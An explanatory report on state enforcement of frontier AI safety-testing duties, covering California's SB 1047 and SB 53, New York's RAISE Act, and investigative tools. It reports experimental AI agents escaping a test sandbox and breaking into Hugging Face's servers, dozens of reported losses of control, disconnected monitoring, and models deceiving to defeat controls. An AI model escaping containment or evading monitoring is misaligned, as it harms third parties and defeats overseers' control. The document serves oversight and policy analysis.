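# State enforcement of AI safety testing duties before serious harm occurs

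## What it means for a state to act before harm

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by a public body over conduct that is risky, misdescribed or in breach of a duty, before serious injury or loss occurs. In the United States, state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, do much of this work. They can demand documents from a company, sue it and ask a court to restrain it, often without identifying an injured customer. States have long used these powers, mainly against false advertising and unfair selling. In 2026 California applied them to how companies test their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the safety of its testing.

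### The officials who can act

In every state and the District of Columbia, the attorney general can enforce a consumer protection statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, according to the Open Casebook course text *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026). Lawyers often call these statutes UDAP laws. California's is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorneys general can also sue *parens patriae*, meaning to protect the well-being of the state's residents.

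A state's first step may be a letter to the company. In September 2025, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about "serious concerns" and asked for more information on its precautions, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*. Such a letter has no legal force, but a state can also issue an investigative subpoena, which orders a company to produce documents or answers before any suit is filed. Some states call this a civil investigative demand. Most attorneys general can issue one, and many can require sworn statements, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021). They don't need a judge's approval or probable cause, which police must show to get a search warrant,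 according to Open Casebook. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, about seven weeks before it sued, and announced it in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

After that, the office can settle, with or without filing a case, or go to court. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* lists the remedies it may win in court, depending on the state: injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something), civil penalties, restitution to consumers, attorneys' fees, and the suspension or loss of a license.

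Attorneys general share enforcement with local officials. District attorneys are county prosecutors who mainly handle crime, and in California they can bring a civil case only where the legislature has authorized it, as it has in the UCL. The California Supreme Court considered how far that authority reaches in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court of Orange County* (2020). The Orange County District Attorney had sued several drug companies, alleging that they agreed to delay a cheaper version of a cholesterol drug. The companies argued that he could seek money only for violations inside his own county, and the court disagreed. The attorney general at the time had sided with the companies on practical grounds, warning that local prosecutors would race each other to settle and keep the penalties. The court took this concern seriously but answered that the legislature had chosen overlapping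 enforcement and that the attorney general can always step in and take over a case.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* also allows suits by city attorneys in cities of more than 750,000 people, the city attorney of a combined city and county, and certain county counsel and city prosecutors. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is a combined city and county, so on the face of the statute its city attorney and district attorney could each bring their own UCL case. These offices often sue jointly instead. In one complaint published by the California Department of Justice, the attorney general and six district attorneys sue together in the name of the People.

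Some agencies that license particular trades can act before a violation occurs. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 5122*, the state's accountancy board can ask a court to stop someone who "is about to engage" in a violation. Training an AI model is not a licensed trade, so no such board oversees AI companies, but section 5122 shows that a legislature has been willing to give an agency this power.

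### How civil enforcement differs from its neighbors

A criminal prosecution aims to punish, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including the defendant's state of mind. The defendant can generally insist on a jury. Civil consumer protection cases require less proof. An attorney general need not show that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on what it said, according to Open Casebook. In California, a judge decides the whole case without a jury, even when the government seeks penalties, under the state supreme court's decision in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court of Alameda County*. The law firm Foley & Lardner reads the court as reasoning that penalties under these statutes exist to prevent or discourage future conduct, which makes them closer to an injunction than to a damages award.

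The same official can sometimes choose between a civil and a criminal case. The California Legislature's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 16754*, part of the state's antitrust law, directs the attorney general and district attorneys to bring "civil actions or criminal proceedings" for the same violations. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, told The San Francisco Standard in 2025 that his office could bring criminal charges in matters of AI and child safety, depending on the allegations. His 2026 case against OpenAI is civil.

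The attorney general can sue earlier than a private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private person can sue under the UCL only after suffering an actual injury and losing money or property. This is a rule of standing, which determines who may bring a particular claim in a particular court. Someone who learns that a company ran a dangerous experiment carelessly, but who has lost nothing, has no UCL claim. The attorney general does, because Proposition 64 did not apply the new requirement to public prosecutors, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Abbott*. The UCL also covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a court can in principle stop a practice before it starts.

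Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under the UCL, up to $2,500 for each violation in the 2026 text of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17206*. The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that states demand penalties "regardless of whether anyone was actually misled or otherwise harmed", and that their lawyers can turn a single act into a multimillion-dollar penalty by multiplying violations. This is a fair description of the power. Whether it is a defect depends on what one thinks penalties are for, but making the state wait for a victim would end most pre-harm enforcement. The concern about multiplying violations is the stronger objection. California addresses it by having the judge set the amount, based on factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and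 what the defendant can pay.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices nationwide. Most states passed their own statutes in the 1960s and 1970s to supplement its work, and these are nicknamed "Little FTC Acts", as the Institute for Legal Reform notes. Under the powers Congress gave it, the FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first breach of its broad ban on unfair or deceptive acts without an earlier order or a specific rule to rely on. By contrast, a California prosecutor can seek penalties for a first breach of the state's law.

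### What a frontier AI test is

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models using more computing power than a threshold set by a frontier AI statute. A "large" frontier developer also exceeds a revenue threshold. These firms write a safety framework, which describes how they test their models for grave dangers and what they do about the results.

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do at its worst. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for a serious misuse, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software and using it to break in, and they score how far it gets. They often run the model without the protections that customers would meet, because they want to see the full extent of its abilities. A high score means that the test has worked, not that the developer has breached a duty. The question then is what the developer does next.

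Testers check a model's safeguards by trying to get around them, as an attacker would. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, or added filters that block dangerous answers.

Both kinds need a sandbox, which is a set of computers closed off from the internet and from the company's other systems, so that a model attempting a cyberattack reaches only dummy targets. People or software monitor what the model does there. Isolation and monitoring matter more now that developers test agents, which are AI programs that carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each one. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the California Department of Justice alleges that the company deliberately leaves off or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. If so, the sandbox and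 the monitoring are the main protections keeping an experimental model from reaching other people's computers.

### Three ways testing can fail

A developer can fail to meet a testing duty by skipping an evaluation that a statute or its own framework calls for, or by running it after release, when the results can no longer inform the decision to release.

A company can also test a model unsafely. If the sandbox has a security gap or nobody monitors the test, the test itself can put the public at risk, even if the company never sells the model.

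A company can also misreport its tests by claiming an evaluation it did not run, leaving out a bad result, or describing a leaky sandbox as secure. Misreporting may not endanger anyone. It is the failure closest to the everyday work of consumer protection lawyers, who have long compared what companies say with what they do.

Each failure requires different proof. To show that a company did not test, the state usually needs its internal records. Unsafe testing leaves traces in computer logs and sometimes on a victim's servers. Misreporting starts with a public statement, but the information needed to check it is generally private. One case can involve more than one failure. The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and of misleading the public about it. It alleges that the company continued experiments despite evidence that its defenses were too weak, rather than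 that it failed to test.

A state that punishes unsafe testing harshly but barely addresses missing tests gives developers a reason to test less.

### From paper breach to serious injury

How early is early? It helps to put the possible situations on a scale, with a toy beside the AI test for comparison.

| Point on the scale | A toy | An AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Paper breach, no risk shown | The maker lacks a required safety certificate, but the toy is sound | The developer publishes its safety framework late, but its tests are sound |
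| Risk shown | A small part comes off; no child has choked | The sandbox has an open route to the internet; no model has used it |
| Near miss or limited intrusion | A child puts the part in her mouth and a parent takes it out | A model gets out and enters another company's servers, with limited damage |
| Serious injury | A child chokes | An escaped or misused model causes deaths or very large losses |

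Pre-harm enforcement covers everything above the bottom row. States have also brought many cases that belong in the bottom row. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over injuries they say ChatGPT has already caused, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, alleges continuing harm to Floridians, including self-harm and violence.

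Action at the "risk shown" point is routine for toys. On 18 June 2026, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of a doll and stroller set that had sold about 2,200 units on Amazon. The set's toy pacifier was small enough to choke a toddler, and the eyes of its plush bear could come off. *BABESIDE Doll and Stroller Children's Toys Recalled* (CPSC, 2026) lists injuries as "None reported". Parents could get free replacements by cutting the bear in half, marking the pacifier with an X and sending in a photograph. Two months later, the CPSC recalled ten times as many sets of wooden beads, again with no reported injuries (*TooyBing Wooden Bead Stacking Toys Recalled*). The CPSC's *Recall List* also includes a baby rattle, dated 12 November.

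Bonta relies on this comparison. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", he said on the day he sued, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. But toy safety is easier to check than the safety of an AI test. Federal rules ban small parts in toys for children under three, and an inspector can check a part by dropping it into a cylinder about the width of a small child's throat. No comparable check exists for the sandbox used in an AI test. The toys were also on sale, so an inspector could buy one, while AI tests happen inside the company. The toy case shows that acting before an injury is normal, but not how a state would know when an AI test is unsafe enough to justify it.

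Near misses cause the most disagreement. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "warning shot", while the state called it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's phrase suggests a new danger from which the whole industry must learn, while the state's suggests a known danger that one company neglected. Both views have some support. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But the state also alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company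 to claim it was surprised.

The dispute is partly about whether an intrusion is already a harm. It surely was one for Hugging Face, since intruders were in its servers. The case is above the bottom row of the table only because it was far less serious than the attacks on power grids and hospitals that California says it fears.

People also disagree about what a near miss predicts. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet ruled on any of it. The incidents can be read as 80 chances of a disaster or as escapes that mostly came to little. Choosing between these readings would require details of how close each incident came to real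 damage, which the state says OpenAI has refused to hand over. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If that is right, it weakens the charge of unusual carelessness, but it also makes the danger look more common.

### The order of the work

To act before harm occurs, a state office must first identify a duty that required the developer to test, to test safely or to report honestly. That duty may come from a statute, the developer's own promises or the general law. The office then needs evidence, most of which the company holds. The legal theory depends on what the office finds. A false statement may support a deception claim. A dangerous experiment may count as an unfair or unlawful practice, or as a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right or interest shared by the community.

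The company may then object that it lacked fair notice, since the Constitution allows a firm to be punished only under a standard it could have known. It may invoke a cure period if the statute gives it time to correct a violation and avoid a suit or penalty. It may also argue that this plaintiff has no standing, or that federal law displaces the state's, which lawyers call preemption. If the claim survives these objections, the court turns to the remedy, which could range from an order to repair a sandbox to a large penalty. Prosecutors consider the remedy much earlier, partly because the economic case for acting early depends on what a court could usefully order.

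## Finding a duty to test in frontier AI statutes

An attorney general who suspects that a developer skipped a safety test must find a law that required the test. The obvious place to look is a statute written for frontier AI, which in California is SB 53. Its requirements depend mostly on what each developer has promised to do. This design came out of a dispute over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law.

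### The dispute over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations in training. It would have required their developers to write a "safety and security protocol" and test for "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

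*SB 1047* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), a legislative analysis, describes the strong powers that the bill gave the attorney general as of June 2024. A developer's protocol had to identify tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the attorney general had reasonable cause to believe that a developer was in violation, he could ask a court for an injunction, a full shutdown or deletion of the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The analysis mentions no such condition for civil penalties. These could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer with an inadequate protocol could therefore have owed these penalties even if its model had harmed nobody.

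Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the legislature to change this. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that penalties before harm might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that AI safety still required original research. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that state officials who had never built a frontier model could easily choose the wrong tests, and that companies would then spend their effort on compliance that did not prevent harm.

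The company proposed that developers write their own protocols and that the state not judge the contents in advance. If a protocol below best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Before any harm, the attorney general could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

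Anthropic was right that nobody had a settled list of good tests. But its alternative relies on the threat of liability after a disaster to deter a company, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company can pay.

Wiener accepted part of the request. He said he had taken "a number of very reasonable amendments", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in injury law.

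The amendments limited what the attorney general could collect, which ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* described more loosely as a limit on his power to sue. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still let him seek an injunction for any violation, with no express requirement of harm. The June version did roughly the reverse, applying the harm condition to injunctions but apparently not to penalties. In the final text, the condition protected only developers, so auditors and operators of large computing clusters could still owe penalties for violations that hurt nobody.

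Under the final bill, a developer that released a model without the required risk assessment would have paid no penalty if the model turned out to be harmless, but the attorney general could have asked a judge to order the assessment. The judge might have refused, because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. In a second letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) still called the injunction power "a vector for overreach", although it now thought that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

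The final version of SB 1047 contained a duty to test. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

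Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved equally dangerous. He did not object to acting early. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes him as writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations.

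### What SB 53 requires

Like the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its computing threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The statute does not cover tests for less serious harms, such as a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user.

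A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, and several of them concern testing:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them;
- how it chooses protections in light of the results;
- how it reviews the assessments and protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
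- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The version on a company's website on the day of a release may therefore not be the one its staff were following, so an investigator needs to establish which version applied on which date.

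A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer can limit the report to basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include this information in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

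A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Because the duty covers only "any assessment," a company that carried out none would have nothing to summarize. The state would have to look to the framework to show that the company should have carried one out.

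SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still be a violation.

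The duty to report incidents is narrower than it first appears. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires that harm has already happened:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
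- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers near misses. If an escaped model breaks into another company's servers and nobody is physically hurt, the developer has to report it under SB 53 only if the model deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. In July 2025, the bill still covered a loss of control that caused only financial or property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a critical failure of their technical controls within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.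 Under the final SB 53, the state therefore learns least about near misses, which are the events most useful to an office trying to act before serious harm.

### Liability without an injury

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, publishes one that does not comply, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Apart from the incident reports, none of these grounds requires an injury or imminent danger, so a developer can owe a penalty for a missing document even if its model is safe. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

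This is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. The state can act before harm to make a company publish its plan, follow it and describe it honestly, but it doesn't prescribe what the plan contains. SB 53 omitted the other half of the proposal, under which a poor plan would have increased a company's liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic still supported SB 53, saying that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that powerful AI would keep advancing even if Congress had not agreed on a law (Anthropic, 2025).

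The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but owes no penalty under this section. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, not district or city attorneys. A single penalty is always less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue that made the company "large".

The section also doesn't mention injunctions. SB 53 allows penalties without harm but doesn't provide for the attorney general to seek an injunction. The final SB 1047 would have allowed injunctions without harm but restricted penalties. To have a court order a missing test, the attorney general needs another law, perhaps the UCL with the SB 53 breach as the unlawful act. SB 53 does not rule this out, since it states that it does not limit remedies under existing law.

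### Does SB 53 require a test that nobody promised?

Frontier AI statutes probably impose a duty to test only in a weak sense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written in September 2025 about a nearly final version of the bill, called it "very light-touch". According to the committee, the bill set no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could comply by publishing a candid statement that it does not test.

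The enacted text supports a somewhat stricter reading. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document with no method of assessment would hardly fit that definition, so a large developer that published one would arguably have failed to publish a "compliant document". The legislature also directed courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. The attorney general therefore has a fair argument that every large developer must have some process for finding out whether its models are dangerous.

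But he can't use this argument to require any particular test. SB 53 does not specify which capabilities a developer must measure, how hard the testers must try, what score should stop a release, or what standard the sandbox must meet. One of its opening findings is that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the legislature did not turn this into a duty.

A developer that promises in its framework to run a cyberattack evaluation before every release violates SB 53 if it skips one, whatever the model turns out to be able to do. If it runs a hurried evaluation with weak tools, whether it has violated the statute depends on how precisely the framework described the work. A rival that never promised a cyberattack evaluation and explains some other approach to the risk can skip the same test without violating the statute. An investigator should therefore begin with the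 company's own framework and list every commitment to do something by a certain time.

### New York's version

The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 removed that ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with published frameworks as its main requirement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows a higher penalty for repeated violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the state's attorney general cannot yet enforce it.

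| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a developer can owe a penalty for | Maximum penalty | Who can sue for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Replaced by later amendments | A violation, with no stated need for harm | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | Attorney general |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in September 2024 | A violation that causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Attorney general |
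| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | A missing or noncompliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a breach of its own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Failure to make required reports, or false statements | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

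In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had released as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project said OpenAI had deployed the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

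The two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised. SB 53 has no rule for resolving an ambiguity in a company's framework. A court could borrow the contract-law rule that an unclear term is read against the party that wrote it. That would be reasonable here, since OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them before the release. But courts are more cautious when the state seeks a penalty, and OpenAI could argue that it lacked fair notice of the stricter reading. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally doesn't settle the matter, because it applies to the statute and not to a company's framework.

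OpenAI's good faith would only partly protect it. The exception for honest and reasonable statements covers a company accused of misleading the public about its compliance, but not one accused of failing to comply with a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would presumably reduce the penalty, but the failure to comply would still be a violation on the face of the statute.

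The attorney general's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is the rate under the UCL, not SB 53. Based on these reports, the case is unlikely to decide what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

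### The incentive to promise less

The Codex dispute could lead a cautious company lawyer to advise the company to write less about its testing. "We will complete an outside cyberattack evaluation before every release" creates a possible violation at each release, while "we evaluate our models as appropriate" creates almost none. If two companies run identical tests, the one that describes them more precisely takes the greater legal risk. A company that does very little testing can protect itself by keeping its description brief.

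Anthropic had warned of a related problem in August 2024. If a law relied on transparency alone, it wrote, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 is a little stronger because it penalizes a company for breaking its promises, but a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

Some pressures discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A company that does so must publish and justify the change, so customers, journalists and officials can compare the versions. If a framework becomes too thin, it may no longer describe how the company approaches each of the ten subjects, and would then not comply. These pressures are likely to have more effect on a developer that already has a detailed framework than on one whose framework was vague from the start.

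Lawmakers could set minimum rules for what developers' protocols must contain. SB 1047 would have required protocols to state their requirements objectively, in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. An early version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The enacted version of SB 53 has neither requirement.

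Anthropic had argued against detailed rules for safety protocols, which it called "wet clay," because it feared such rules would lock the industry into poor practices. It added that training can take months, so a developer cannot list every later test before it starts. These are good reasons not to fix the tests in a statute or demand a full list before training, but weaker reasons to accept promises that nobody can check. A legislature could let each company choose its tests and still require it to state, before release, which ones it will run and what result would make it stop. A company might still comply by choosing a few easy tests and describing them fully, so the law would also have to name the dangers that every developer must test for.

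Independent audits are the other common answer. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework needs something definite to check, and can report that a passage is too vague to audit. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added yearly audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing profession time to grow. By September the bill had lost both the audit requirement and a maximum penalty of $10 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these changes as concessions to opponents. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for independent audits.

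An audit of this kind would have helped with a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor would probably have pointed out the ambiguity before a release depended on it. It would help less with a framework that is clear but weak, since a company that promises one easy test and runs it will pass.

California returned to auditing with AB 1405, which became law in 2026. In July 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as requiring auditors of AI systems to enroll with a state agency, follow accepted industry practices and avoid financial ties to the companies they audit. It would also bar them from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. But these rules covered only audits required by another California statute, and the committee noted that no such requirement yet existed, so the bill as described did not oblige any developer to hire an auditor.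 The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bill partly because the field lacked agreed standards for audits.

The 2025 version of SB 813, another California law of 2026, offered developers an incentive instead of imposing a duty. A developer could have its model certified by a private body designated by the attorney general. If someone later sued over harm from the model, the court would presume that the developer was not liable unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. To get this protection, a developer would have to meet standards it had not written alone, which could counter the temptation to promise little. But the protection would matter only after someone had been hurt, and a developer that never applied for certification would have broken no duty that the attorney general could enforce before harm occurred.

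## Getting evidence about tests the public cannot see

Consumer protection offices usually learn of a problem from the people it has hurt, such as a customer who files a complaint after paying for a roof repair that never happens. When an AI developer skips an evaluation or runs one in a poorly isolated sandbox, there may be no injured person to complain, so the state has to learn of the failure from the company, its staff or an outsider.

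In July 2026 that outsider was Hugging Face. According to a letter from fifteen attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped, and connected its models to the attack only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. A victim with a weaker security team might not have detected the intrusion.

### How a state finds out

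SB 53's incident reports are a weak source of evidence because they cover few near misses and go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The public can also report incidents to that office, which helps if an outsider notices one before the developer does.

Employees know much more about these tests than the public does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise such concerns inside the company. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that a test went wrong would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which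 covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. That law might not protect someone who reports an experiment that was reckless but broke no clear rule.

Some employees talk to reporters instead. The fifteen attorneys general drew heavily on a Reuters article in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that evaluations produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The article also said that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. An office can learn from a leak like this what to ask for, but it still needs documents or a named witness to prove the claims. When the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena, it invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward.

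System cards are less likely to reveal a failed test, since the developer writes them and chooses what to include. They are more useful for framing questions. If a card mentions an outside cyberattack evaluation, the office can ask the developer for the evaluator's full report. It can also generally use investigative subpoenas to get evidence from third parties, including the evaluator, the company that rents out the computers, and the victim of an intrusion. A private confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse a witness from answering a subpoena.

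Another government may already have the records a state needs. In late September a senior FTC official confirmed to Reuters an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for records of safety incidents. Federal law lets the FTC share these records with state law enforcers who agree to keep them confidential. States also share records with each other. A partner at Troutman Pepper Locke, the law firm that published *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), expected Alabama to pass OpenAI's answers to other states.

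### Letters before subpoenas

An office that has heard of a failure often starts with a preservation letter, which tells the company to keep its records. The office needs no special power to send one, because a company must already keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The letter makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't expect one. Speed matters with AI tests because test environments are often temporary and logs are bulky, so a company may routinely delete them.

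The fifteen attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 3 August 2026. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the group, which also included the attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. They listed eleven categories of material to preserve, including records of the intrusion and its discovery, the unreleased model involved, any earlier intrusions, and staff concerns about safeguards in testing. They warned of "spoliation sanctions", the penalties a court can impose for destroying evidence, and demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

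The letter's signatories also asked OpenAI to stop some of its testing. A press release from the Iowa Attorney General's Office described this as a request to stop "all tests that led to this hacking". The letter specified internal evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and OpenAI could resume them once it had shown that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. The signatories cited no particular statute that would let them impose a halt, so this was a request backed by the threat of a lawsuit.

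The request for a pause in testing was risky because the attorneys general did not also ask OpenAI to hold back models it could no longer test. The company could have complied and still released a model without knowing how dangerous it was. Tying the pause in testing to a pause in releases would have prevented this.

An office can also just ask a company questions, though how much it learns depends on whether the company needs something from it. In October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's lawyers for information about the company's plan to become a for-profit business. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that she could in theory have challenged the plan, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to answer her.

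Thirty-five attorneys general sent a letter to xAI, another AI developer, about sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. They asked how the company would prevent such images and remove existing ones, but most of their states had announced no formal investigation. A company can answer such a letter vaguely. Mondaq's *35 State AGs Don't Grok XAI, Issue Letter Of Concern* observes that attorneys general use letters like this to draw public attention even where they lack a clear path to enforcement.

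### What it takes to enforce a subpoena

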